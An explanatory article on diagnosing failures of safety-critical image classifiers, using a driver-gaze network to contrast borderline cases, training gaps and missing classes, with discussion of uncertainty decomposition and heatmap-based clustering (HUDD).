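# Root causes of neural network failures in safety-critical perception: borderline cases, training gaps and incomplete class definitions

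## How a perception network fails, and what engineers mean by a root cause

A perception network is a neural network (a program that learns its behaviour from examples) that turns camera images into information a machine can act on, such as where a driver is looking, which traffic sign is ahead, or whether someone has left a child in the car. In a safety-critical system, a wrong output can contribute to an injury. Engineers call a wrong output a failure, and the image that produced it a failure-inducing image (some papers write "error-inducing").

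A single test can turn up thousands of these images. Engineers sort them into groups and look for what the images in each group have in common. The images may lie close to the line between two possible answers. They may show a situation missing from the training examples, or one for which none of the network's possible outputs is correct. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and engineers can't always tell from the images alone which explanation is right.

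### Image classifiers

A classifier assigns each input to one of a set of classes. An image classifier receives its input as a grid of numbers. In *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2026) gives the example of a colour photograph of a cat, 800 by 600 pixels, which a computer stores as three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for every pixel. If the camera moves, all the pixels change, even though the cat is the same. There is no obvious way to write down the steps for getting from such a grid to the word "cat", as a programmer can for sorting a list.

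Engineers collect images and attach the correct class, or label, to each. The images the network learns from are called the training set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Engineers then run the trained network on a separate set of images, the test set, and measure its accuracy, which is the share of outputs that are correct. Krishna advises using the test set only once, at the very end, because a developer who tunes a network to the test images no longer knows how it will perform on new ones.

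A network can be much less accurate on new images than on the images it was trained on. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) trained a deep neural network (DNN) to classify head positions in pictures of six computer-generated faces and tested it on a seventh. Its accuracy was 94.45% on the training set and 44.07% on the test set.

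Before training, engineers also fix the class set, the list of classes the network can output. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* describes a common design in which the network computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. These add up to one across the listed classes, so no probability remains for "none of these". A network with only the classes "cat" and "dog" will classify a photograph of a horse as one or the other. This design rests on what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, which is that the data contain a predefined set of classes and no others exist in the world.

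Developers can drop that assumption. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) covers open set recognition, in which a system must correctly classify inputs from known classes and reject all others. This task is harder because the unknown classes could be anything. One early method, OpenMax, adds a layer to an existing network to estimate how likely an input is to belong to an unknown class. Krishna notes that classifiers today can handle an open-ended range of categories. A fixed class set is thus a design choice, and the gaze network described below uses one.

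Some perception networks output numbers instead of classes, and their output counts as a failure when its error exceeds a set tolerance. Fahmy and colleagues also studied a network that locates 27 points on a face, such as points along the brows and mouth. They counted its output as a failure when the points were, on average, more than four pixels from their true positions.

### A network that classifies gaze direction

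The main example comes from IEE, which supplies sensing systems to the car industry and worked with Fahmy and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg. IEE was developing a system that uses a camera on the instrument panel to determine where a driver is looking. In one of the designs it evaluated, one network finds landmarks on the driver's face and crops the image to the eyes. Two more networks, one for each eye, then classify the direction of gaze.

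The eight classes are top left, top centre, top right, middle left, middle right, bottom left, bottom centre and bottom right. They correspond to the squares of a three-by-three grid without the middle one. Each class covers 45 degrees of a circle. "Top centre", for example, runs from 67.5 to 112.5 degrees, and the neighbouring classes begin at those limits.

The researchers used UnityEyes, a simulator that draws realistic images of the eye region, because collecting and labelling photographs of drivers is expensive. The simulator draws each image from parameters such as gaze angle, head angle and light brightness. The gaze angle automatically determines the label, so an image drawn at 90 degrees is labelled "top centre". The researchers trained the gaze network on 61,063 of these images and tested it on 132,630 others. It classified 95.95% of the test images correctly and misclassified the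 other 5,371.

### What the failing images have in common

Three causes matter most when engineers examine failures like these.

- A borderline case is an input close to the line that separates two classes, such as an eye at 66 degrees that the network places in "top centre", although that class begins at 67.5.
- A training gap is a situation that is absent or rare in the training data, as when the network has learned from very few images of drivers with their heads fully turned.
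- An incomplete class definition is a set of classes with no correct label for a situation that occurs, such as a driver whose eyes point straight ahead, at the missing middle square.

The gaze network's failures included clear examples of borderline cases and incomplete class definitions. In two groups of failing images, Fahmy and colleagues found gaze angles close to a class limit. In another group, the eyes looked at the middle centre, and the network classified them sometimes as "top centre" and sometimes as "top left". The labelling rule contributed to this problem because it uses only the gaze angle, so it assigns one of the eight outer directions even to an eye that looks straight ahead. A further group showed closed eyes, which also have no class.

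The clearest case of a training gap comes from a head-position network that processed real photographs. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022), which describes the software tool behind these studies, attributes one group of the network's failures to an incomplete training set. The people in those images had their faces turned left and their eyes looking right.

Apparent failures can also come from simulator artefacts and label errors in the data. A simulator artefact is an unrealistic image that arises because engineers cannot fully control the simulator. One group of gaze failures showed faces in positions that a real driver would be unlikely to take, with the pupil barely visible. Such failures may be poor evidence of how the network would behave in a car. A label error is a wrong answer recorded in the data. For example, if someone labels a photograph "top left" when the eye points to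 100 degrees, the test counts the network's correct answer, "top centre", as a failure. Simulated images largely avoid label errors because their labels come from the simulator's parameters. Real photographs need labelling by hand, and Fahmy and colleagues assume that these labels are correct most of the time.

Which explanation engineers choose affects what they do next. For borderline cases and training gaps, the *HUDD* paper recommends retraining on additional images. For borderline cases, it also suggests a countermeasure such as a second camera at a different angle. A missing class requires a change to the network, and an artefact requires a better simulator. The same group of images can fit more than one category. The 2020 study puts gaze angles near a class limit under an incomplete training set, while the 2022 paper lists borderline cases as a separate cause.

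### The meaning of "root cause"

In ordinary engineering, a root cause is something that can be removed. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, 2017), the international vocabulary for software engineers, defines it as a "source of a defect such that if it is removed", that defect "is decreased or removed". Electropedia, the corresponding vocabulary for electrical engineers, likewise describes *root cause analysis* (2015) as a systematic search for a cause so that it can be removed by changing a design, process or procedure. In a conventional program, the search may end at a faulty line of code, which a programmer corrects.

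Engineers can rarely trace a neural network's failure to a faulty line of code. The network's behaviour depends on layers of hundreds of neurons, simple computing units whose weights come from training, and an engineer who reads through the weights will not find the reason for a particular output. Fahmy and colleagues cite the ISO definition and adapt it for systems built on neural networks, where root cause analysis "consists in characterizing system inputs" that lead to wrong results. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in the same way. Its example is a network that classifies who or what occupies a car seat. If many of the failing images show a child seat with a bag in it, the root cause in this sense is "bags in child seats".

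Such a description is a step short of what the ISO definition requires. Fahmy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that labels most female doctors as nurses. The failing images show doctors with long hair. That shared feature led engineers to the source of the failures, a training set with a severe imbalance between men and women, which they can change.

A feature shared by a group of failures can also point to a fault outside the data. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) note that their method could reveal any fault that affects the output, including a missing layer in the network, but cannot determine the underlying cause automatically. They advise inspecting the groups for major problems such as a missing class, then retraining, and changing the network's structure if accuracy does not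 improve enough. Under the ISO definition, a supposed source of failures counts as a root cause only if removing it reduces them.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

An accuracy of about 96% is an average over the images in the test set, so it can hide failures on a small group of images. UnityEyes chooses the horizontal angle of the head at random between 160 degrees (turned right) and 220 degrees (turned left), with every angle equally likely. At either extreme one eye is barely visible, and the network's output may be unreliable. Only about one thirtieth of the images are within one degree of either extreme. A network that failed on all of these and was right about everything else would score 96.7%, slightly more than the real gaze network did.

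The calculation shows how much an average can conceal, but it doesn't establish that the gaze network was worse when heads were turned. Fahmy and colleagues argue this from the way the simulator draws its images and give no separate accuracy for that position. Their concern is still practical, because drivers turn their heads at junctions and when they change lanes, and a position that is rare in the test set may be common or dangerous on the road.

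Researchers in medical imaging call the same problem hidden stratification. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes systems that perform well on average but fail on medically important subsets of patients or images. Developers cannot always identify those subsets from the information they have, such as age or the make of a scanner. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) explains that suspected subgroups are hard to check because real data have no labels for the true hidden groups. Simulated images help because researchers can compare the groups they find with the parameters used to make each image.

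Safety standards for cars, chiefly ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, require more than an accuracy score. In functional safety analysis, engineers identify the conditions in which each component could lead to a hazard, devise countermeasures such as a redundant sensor, and demonstrate that the unsafe conditions are unlikely to occur. An accuracy target can support that demonstration, but engineers remain liable for hazardous situations missing from their test set.

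The consequences of a failure matter as well as its frequency, but an accuracy figure gives every failure equal weight. Attaoui and colleagues (2023) point out that objects in child seats may be very common, but the resulting failures cause false alarms and no hazard. A misclassified gaze, however, can prevent the system from detecting that a driver is not watching the road.

### Sorting failures into clusters

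Checking all 5,371 failing images for unsafe conditions is slow, and engineers can easily miss a rare pattern. Sorting the images by their wrong output would not be enough. Among the gaze failures, the network gave the output "top centre" both for eyes near the boundary with "top right" and for eyes looking at the middle centre, and it gave several different outputs for the middle-centre images.

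Researchers therefore use clustering, a family of methods in which an algorithm divides a collection into groups, or clusters, whose members resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The algorithm does not require a list of causes in advance, only a measure of how alike two images are. Some studies base this measure on the appearance of the images, others on the activity inside the network. A cluster of failure-inducing images that presumably share one cause is called a root cause cluster. The shared cause is a presumption because the algorithm only groups the images, and an engineer must look at a few from each cluster to decide what they have in common. Fahmy and colleagues obtained 16 clusters from the gaze network's failures, so an engineer who inspects five images from each would look at 80 images, or 1.49% of the total.

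## Theory: how the three causes differ and when they can be told apart

The resemblance between images in a cluster doesn't by itself explain why the network failed on them. The explanation depends on how probable each class is for such an image (borderline cases), how many similar images the network learned from (training gaps), and which classes it can output (incomplete class definitions).

### Formal definitions

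Let x be an image and C the set of classes. Let p(y | x) be the probability that y is the correct class given the image x. Among all occasions that would produce x, it is the share on which y is correct. It depends on the drivers and cameras, not on the network's output. Let p_train(x) be the density of the training data at x, which is high where many training images resemble x and low where few do.

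- In a borderline case, the two largest values of p(y | x) are nearly equal, for example 0.52 for "top centre" and 0.48 for "top right". The best possible classifier would choose "top centre" and still be wrong on 48% of such occasions.
- In a training gap, p_train(x) is close to zero although images like x occur in use. One class may be almost certain given the image, but the network has had few or no examples from which to learn it.
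- With an incomplete class definition, the true state lies outside C. Every output is wrong, however much data the network has learned from.

One image can fit the definitions of more than one cause. If a driver's head is fully turned, a position that is rare in the training data, their gaze may also fall almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. The density of training data around an image depends on how engineers measure similarity. A training set can cover every gaze angle well and still contain few images that combine a certain angle with a turned head and dim light.

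A training gap doesn't guarantee a failure, because a network often handles unfamiliar images correctly. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) therefore distinguishes detecting unfamiliar images from predicting errors. Its classifier sorts the outputs of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, into correct answers and three kinds of error: those on ordinary images, on corrupted images and on images altered by an attacker. It chose the right category 73.0% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error categories record how the researchers produced each image, so an error on an "ordinary" image could still come from a borderline case or a training gap.

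The formal definition of a borderline case also requires more than closeness to a class limit. If the gaze angle could be determined exactly from an image, an eye at 66 degrees would be "top right" with probability 1, even though "top centre" begins only 1.5 degrees away. It becomes a borderline case when the image leaves some doubt about the angle.

### A worked example at the gaze thresholds

The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of the real gaze network. Suppose that the class thresholds lie every 45 degrees, as they do in that network, and that every gaze angle is equally likely. Suppose also that the network in effect estimates the angle with a normally distributed error, with mean zero and a standard deviation σ of 3 degrees, and outputs the class that contains its estimate.

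The eye at 66 degrees lies 1.5 degrees below the threshold at 67.5. The network misclassifies it when the error exceeds 1.5 degrees in the upward direction, which is half a standard deviation. About 31% of normally distributed values lie beyond that point. At a distance d from the nearest threshold, the probability of failure is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The threshold at the other end of the class is too far away to matter.)

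The overall failure rate follows from a simple argument. An error of e degrees pushes the estimate into the next class only if the eye lies within e degrees of the threshold on that side. When classes are w degrees wide and all angles are equally likely, this happens with probability e/w. The failure rate is therefore the average size of the error divided by w. For normally distributed errors the average size is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so

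failure rate ≈ 0.8 × σ / w = 0.8 × 3 / 45 = 5.3%.

| Distance from the nearest threshold | Failure probability, σ = 3° | Failure probability, σ = 1.5° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5° | 31% | 16% |
| 3° | 16% | 2.3% |
| 6° | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Average over all angles | 5.3% | 2.7% |

More training data may shrink the angle error. Halving the error halves the failure rate, but the network still fails half the time on an eye exactly at a threshold. The remaining failures also lie closer to the thresholds. With an error of 3 degrees, 79% of failures lie within 3 degrees of a threshold, a band that holds 13% of all angles. With an error of 1.5 degrees, 98% of failures lie within that band. Wider classes also lower the failure rate. Four classes of 90 degrees would bring it down to 2.7% without any improvement in the network.

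The real gaze network failed on 4.05% of its test images. If all of these were threshold failures of this kind, the formula would give an angle error of about 2.3 degrees. Some involved closed eyes or eyes looking straight ahead, so the true angle error may be smaller.

Research on gaze estimation from photographs suggests that an error of roughly 3 degrees is realistic. *Offset Calibration for Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation via Gaze Decomposition* (2019) analyses an estimator's errors in the horizontal and vertical gaze angles on a public set of photographs. Part of the error was a bias that was fairly constant for each person but differed between people, with a mean square of 16.2 square degrees (a root mean square of about 4 degrees). The variance within each person averaged 12.9 square degrees (a standard deviation of about 3.6 degrees). *Towards End-to-end Video-based Eye-Tracking*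 (2020) models the personal bias as a normal distribution with a spread of 3 degrees. These figures do not carry over exactly to the gaze classes, because they measure errors in where the eye points, whereas the classes use the direction around a circle.

### Does a borderline case mean that training data are missing?

Fahmy and colleagues (2020) attribute the near-threshold gaze failures in their study to an "incomplete training set", which is a different cause under the definitions above. Whether they are right depends on what limits the network's precision near the threshold.

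A training gap is the right explanation if the image contains enough information to settle the answer but the network has seen too few examples to use it. A network trained on only a few images of eyes between 60 and 75 degrees could place the limit at 64 or 71 degrees and fit its training data equally well. More images from that range would settle where the limit lies. A training gap may well explain failures on simulated images, because the simulator uses the same gaze angle to position the eye and determine the label. Unless an eyelid or coarse pixels hide the pupil, the angle should be quite precisely measurable from the image.

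Even so, images near the thresholds were not scarce in the gaze network's training set. Fahmy and colleagues report that UnityEyes picks gaze angles uniformly, so about 4,070 of the 61,063 training images should lie within 1.5 degrees of one of the eight thresholds. The training set can therefore be "incomplete" only in a subtler sense. Telling 66 degrees from 69 requires more precision than telling 45 from 90, so a density of images that is sufficient in the middle of a class may be too low at its edge. Some combinations of angle, head position and light may also be rare.

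The description is wrong if the image does not determine the answer. For example, a camera can locate the pupil and so infer the eye's optical axis, the line through the centres of the pupil and the cornea. But a person looks along a slightly different line, the visual axis, which runs to the most sensitive spot on the retina. *A Review and Analysis of Eye-Gaze Estimation Systems* (2017) reports that the angle between the two is around 5 degrees and differs from person to person. *Towards High Performance Low Complexity Calibration in Appearance Based Gaze Estimation* (2020) concludes that some components of gaze "cannot be estimated from appearance". Two drivers whose eyes look identical to the camera may therefore be looking in directions on opposite sides of a threshold. More photographs of other people would not help distinguish them, but calibrating the system to each driver would, by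 measuring the offset while the driver looks at a few known points.

In principle, engineers can distinguish training gaps from borderline cases by training on increasingly large datasets and plotting the failure rate near the threshold. If the rate keeps falling towards zero, the failures came from missing data. If it levels off, either the remaining images contain too little information to settle the class, or the network is too simple to use the information they contain. Overall accuracy can't show this difference clearly because it combines failures near the threshold with all the others.

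### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The general terms for this difference are aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The terms come from risk analysis and reliability engineering. Hüllermeier and Waegeman made them widely known in machine learning with a 2021 survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

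*JUCAL* (2026) counts overlap between classes as aleatoric uncertainty and says that more samples of the same kind cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the distribution p(y | x) itself, so someone who knew that distribution exactly would have none, even about an image for which two classes were equally probable. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) relates both kinds to the density of training examples, with aleatoric uncertainty higher where examples are dense and conflict with each other, and epistemic uncertainty higher where examples are few. Borderline cases match this description of aleatoric uncertainty, and training gaps match that of epistemic uncertainty.

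Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only relative to what the system measures. *JUCAL* points out that engineers can reduce it by adding features to the input. In gaze estimation, a second camera or a calibration step does this.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction precise by splitting a network's expected error on an image into two terms. The aleatoric term is the error that the best possible predictor would still make, and the epistemic term, called the regret, is the network's excess over that. If the network outputs the less probable class for the borderline image with probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, it is wrong with probability 0.52, of which 0.48 was unavoidable and 0.04 is regret. In a training gap, "top centre" might have probability 0.98 while the network outputs "top right". Even if "top right" accounts for all of the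 remaining 0.02, the probability of error is 0.98, of which 0.96 is regret.

This scheme does not handle incomplete class definitions well. If the driver is looking straight ahead and the class set has no class for that, even the best possible predictor is wrong with probability 1. Because the formula takes the class set as fixed, the whole error counts as unavoidable and the regret is zero, although adding one class could remove the failure.

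Nobody knows p(y | x) for real images, so engineers have to estimate the two parts. A common method is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Let p₁ to p_M be the class probabilities that M networks output for one image, and let p̄ be their average. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the classes c. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes share it equally. The estimates are

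total uncertainty = H(p̄)

aleatoric uncertainty = the average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric.

Suppose two networks classify an eye near 67.5 degrees, and each gives "top centre" and "top right" a probability of one half. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead one network gives "top centre" a probability of one and the other gives "top right" a probability of one, the average prediction and the total uncertainty are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic because it comes from disagreement between the networks.

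The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea et al., 2024) contrasts an unfamiliar object that is clearly visible with one hidden from the camera. A person may be able to name the unfamiliar object, so the system should ask someone. Asking about the hidden object is pointless, so the system needs a new picture.

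### The dispute over separating the two in practice

An early study, *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022), found that learning one kind of uncertainty affected the other and that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles separated the two kinds best overall.

The strongest evidence against separation comes from a much larger test, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024). It applied the entropy formulas to twelve methods on ImageNet and compared how the two estimates ranked the images. The rank correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both estimates put the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, eleven of the twelve methods reached at least 0.93.

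Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and therefore less familiar to a network. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45 and attributed the rest to the formulas. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a separate measure of how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training data.

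de Jong and colleagues, who revised their paper in February 2026, reject correlation as a test. If ambiguity and unfamiliarity tend to occur together in the data, accurate estimates of them must correlate too. They propose changing one source of uncertainty at a time and checking which estimate responds. In one experiment they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the other they scrambled a growing share of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric one.

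None of the methods passed completely. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, when it should have stayed level. The most encouraging result came from an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet with the entropy formulas. Its epistemic estimate followed the amount of training data and had almost no correlation (0.015) with the effect of label noise. Its aleatoric estimate followed the noise but also had a correlation of 0.947 with the effect of dataset size. A high epistemic estimate from such an ensemble is therefore reasonable evidence of a training gap, but a high aleatoric estimate is poor evidence of a borderline case.

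The result depends on how the networks were built. When de Jong and colleagues started all the members of an ensemble from the same pretrained weights, a common shortcut, the epistemic estimates shrank and the two kinds of uncertainty became almost completely mixed. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Studies published in 2026 used a better reference for the truth. Paplhám and colleagues used image collections in which several people had labelled each picture, and treated the distribution of human answers as the true p(y | x). One of these collections, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts of uncertainty correlated at 0.87, far above the unavoidable share that Mucsányi and colleagues had estimated for ImageNet, so a high correlation between estimates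 can be accurate.

Having two estimates instead of one helped little in deciding which images a network should refuse, even where the true risk and the regret clearly differed. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on two image collections, scoring each choice from 0 (the best achievable) to 1 (random). Combining both estimates lowered the score by only 4% on one collection, to 0.40, and 9% on the other, to 0.28.

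Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided human labels by taking the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generating the outputs from known functions with known noise. This let them calculate the true uncertainties. Mucsányi is also an author of this study, which moderates the 2024 finding. By one common definition of epistemic uncertainty, the mixing is "less severe than previously reported". For ordinary ensembles of neural networks, estimates of the two uncertainties were slightly less correlated than the true values. But the methods that mixed the two least were not the ones that tracked the true values best. All of the tasks involved predicting a number from tabular data, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers.

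That caution applies to several newer methods. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation between aleatoric and epistemic estimates among the methods it compares on three sets of numerical data, but low correlation alone does not show that either estimate is right. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) gives more evidence than low correlation. It trains one part of a network on prediction error and another on persistent ambiguity in the labels. The correlation fell substantially on five benchmarks. The aleatoric estimates also followed ambiguity in the human labels, and the epistemic estimates were more sensitive to prediction error and the amount of data. To use this method, engineers need a record of which training examples are ambiguous.

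*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on networks that outline structures such as lung nodules, using medical scans and photographs that four or five specialists had annotated. Ensembles again did best. But in every combination with a dedicated epistemic component, the epistemic estimate averaged less than a fifth of the aleatoric one, so the total uncertainty was mostly aleatoric. Multiplying the epistemic estimate by a constant did not fix this.

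Other researchers doubt the categories themselves. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories cannot cover everything researchers use them for, and that the entropy formulas can be poor estimates of the quantities they are meant to measure. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for a machine learning conference, reviews popular definitions that contradict each other. The missing class is a good example of the problem, since it belongs in neither category.

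The experiments support using an ensemble trained from scratch to help engineers decide which clusters to examine first for missing data, but it cannot diagnose a single image. De Jong and colleagues tested averages over whole datasets, and they warn that these estimates are not ready for high-stakes use without thorough testing in the intended application.

### Why a network can be confident when no class is correct

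When an eye looks straight ahead and none of a network's eight classes fits, the network often assigns higher probabilities to some classes than to others, for several reasons. An even split of 12.5% each would indicate uncertainty.

A network may lose the information that makes an input unusual when it converts the image into the internal features it uses to compute class scores. Wizgall and colleagues describe feature collapse, in which a network gives inputs from unrelated regions the same features as its training examples, so nothing later in the network can distinguish them from those examples. One remedy, spectral normalisation, limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input. In their tests, it helped networks keep different inputs apart. It improved estimates of epistemic uncertainty for methods that rely on a single network's features but made no difference for ensembles.

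The networks in an ensemble all learn from the same images and the same list of classes, so they can all give the same wrong answer. If every network wrongly gives "top left" a probability of 99%, both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimates are close to zero.

Engineers also want to know whether an image belongs to any listed class, whereas a classifier learns to estimate which listed class is most likely. Paplhám and colleagues show that the ideal score for detecting unfamiliar images is the ratio of an image's density among unfamiliar inputs to its density among familiar ones. This ratio does not involve the class labels and, unlike epistemic uncertainty, does not fade as training data grow. In their tests on CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods by how well they identified regret was only weakly correlated with the ranking by how well they detected unfamiliar images (0.18 and 0.04 for two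 kinds of unfamiliar image).

The gaze network is a more complicated case, because its labelling rule assigns every straight-ahead eye to one of the eight outer directions. Its training set may well have included such eyes, with labels that were close to arbitrary. If the pupil sits 20 pixels from the centre of the eye, a sideways error of one pixel changes the apparent direction by about 3 degrees. If it sits 2 pixels away, the same error changes it by about 27 degrees, more than half the width of a class. Eyes that look almost identical can therefore have different labels. A network that learned this pattern accurately would spread its probabilities over several classes, and the ensemble formulas would give high aleatoric uncertainty, as they do for a borderline case. The varied outputs that Fahmy and colleagues found in their straight-ahead cluster are consistent with this.

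A missing class can therefore produce either confident outputs or apparent ambiguity, depending on whether the situation was in the training data and how it was labelled. Testing can also fail to reveal the missing class, because the network's output for a straight-ahead eye counts as correct if it happens to match the arbitrary label.

### What each cause predicts

Engineers cannot reliably identify a cause from how the failures look or from the uncertainty estimates, but they can test a diagnosis by making a change and checking whether the failures change as expected. They can add data and retrain, redefine the classes, or ask several annotators to label the same images.

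The predictions hold only if the change is a fair test. Annotators need a "none of these" option, because if they must choose among eight directions for an eye looking straight ahead, they will disagree and the image will look like a borderline case. They may also all agree on the same wrong class if a driver's personal offset moves the true gaze across a threshold, and the failure will then look like a training gap.

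| Cause | Add training images of the situation and retrain | Redefine the classes and retrain | Ask several annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline case | Failures may fall if the network's precision improves. Those that remain stay near the threshold. | Moving a threshold moves the failures. Merging the two neighbouring classes removes the failures between them. | Answers split between the two neighbouring classes. |
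| Training gap | Failures in that situation fall clearly. | Little change, unless the new classes no longer require the distinction that the network gets wrong. | Most annotators agree on a listed class that the network missed. |
| Incomplete class definition | Every output remains wrong while the class set stays the same. The network may become more confident. | Failures fall once the class set includes the missing state and the training images have the new label. | Most annotators choose "none of these". Without that option, their answers may scatter. |

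## Studies that compare clusters of failures with simulator settings

Retraining a network or consulting several annotators takes time, so engineers usually start with the failing images they already have. For simulated images, they can also look up the settings used to generate each one, such as the gaze angle and how far the eyelids are open. If the images in a cluster have similar settings, those settings may indicate why the network failed.

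Researchers at the University of Luxembourg tested two clustering methods in this way. HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) groups failing images by the activity they produce inside the failing network. SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction) groups them by appearance. Both methods also use the clusters to choose images for retraining.

### How HUDD groups failing images

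HUDD relies on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to estimate how much each pixel contributes to a classification.

The network first processes an image as usual, while LRP records how strongly each neuron responds (its activation). LRP then starts from the score of the chosen class and works backwards, dividing that score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. A neuron i receives the relevance

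R_i = Σ_k (z_ik / Σ_j z_jk) × R_k

where k runs over the neurons in the next layer, j runs over all neurons in the same layer as i, and z_ik is the contribution of neuron i to neuron k. For linear layers, Fahmy and colleagues set z_ik to the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to k, and count negative weights as zero.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6 and receives signals from three others, with activations of 4, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 1 and −2. Their contributions are 2, 1 and 0, so they receive relevances of 4, 2 and 0, which still add up to 6.

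Repeating this for every neuron in a layer gives a heatmap, a table of relevance scores for that layer. The gaze network uses AlexNet, a common design for image classifiers. A heatmap has 169 × 256 = 43,264 entries for AlexNet's eighth layer and 4,096 for its tenth. HUDD makes a heatmap of every layer for every failing image, then rescales the entries in each layer so that the smallest value among all the failing images becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

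The difference between two images at a given layer is the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. The 5,371 gaze failures give about 14.4 million pairs of images to compare at each layer.

HUDD passes these distances to hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. HUDD uses Ward linkage, which at each step chooses the merger that adds least to the variation within clusters. Unless stopped, the algorithm would merge all the images into one cluster, so HUDD needs a stopping point.

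To find one, it computes the weighted average intra-cluster distance (WICD):

WICD = (1/K) × Σ_j (n_j / n) × ICD_j

Here K is the number of clusters, n_j is the number of images in cluster j, n is the total number of images, and ICD_j is the average distance between pairs of images in cluster j. If one cluster has 90 images with an average distance of 2 and another has 10 images with an average distance of 6, the WICD is (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6) / 2 = 1.2.

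The WICD falls as the number of clusters grows, steeply at first and then more slowly. For each layer, HUDD finds the bend in this curve, beyond which extra clusters mostly split small groups into tiny ones. It then keeps the clusters from the layer with the lowest WICD.

Fahmy and colleagues regard that layer as the one with the most cohesive clusters, but the formula also favours layers with more clusters or fewer entries. The shares n_j / n already add up to one, so dividing by K lowers the score of any layer with more clusters. Distances also tend to be smaller in layers with fewer entries, because there are fewer differences to add up. If typical entries differ by the same amount in the eighth and tenth layers of AlexNet, distances in the eighth will be 3.25 times those in the tenth.

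### What a heatmap can establish

HUDD is based on the assumption that images with the same root cause have similar heatmaps. Work on LRP gives some reasons to doubt the converse, that similar heatmaps indicate the same cause.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) examines the LRP rule that ignores negative weights. It finds that the calculation converges to a rank-1 matrix as it passes back through the layers. In that limit, choosing a different output for LRP to explain changes the heatmap's overall strength but not its pattern. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) discusses the related problem that heatmaps of this type can look sensible to a person yet barely change when someone randomises the network's weights.

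*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes how to alter a network, without changing its outputs, so that the same rule assigns nearly all the relevance to parts of the image that cannot affect the result. The July 2026 review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also notes that some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that has no influence.

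Two heatmaps may therefore be alike because the images look alike, even if the network failed on them for different reasons. The convergence builds up over many layers, so it should have less effect if HUDD selects a layer near the output. But a HUDD cluster is better evidence that the network processed some images similarly than that it failed on them for the same reason.

### Five clusters of gaze failures

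Fahmy and colleagues published examples from five of the gaze network's clusters, which they numbered C1 to C5.

| Cluster | What the images share | Likely explanation | Settings that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Unlikely face positions, pupil barely visible | Simulator artefact | Head angles, distance from pupil to eyelid |
| C2 | Closed eyes | Incomplete class definition | Opening of the eyelids |
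| C3 | Gaze just across the limit between "top right" and "top centre" | Borderline case | Gaze angle |
| C4 | Gaze close to a class limit | Borderline case | Gaze angle |
| C5 | Eyes looking at the middle centre | Incomplete class definition | Distance from pupil to centre |

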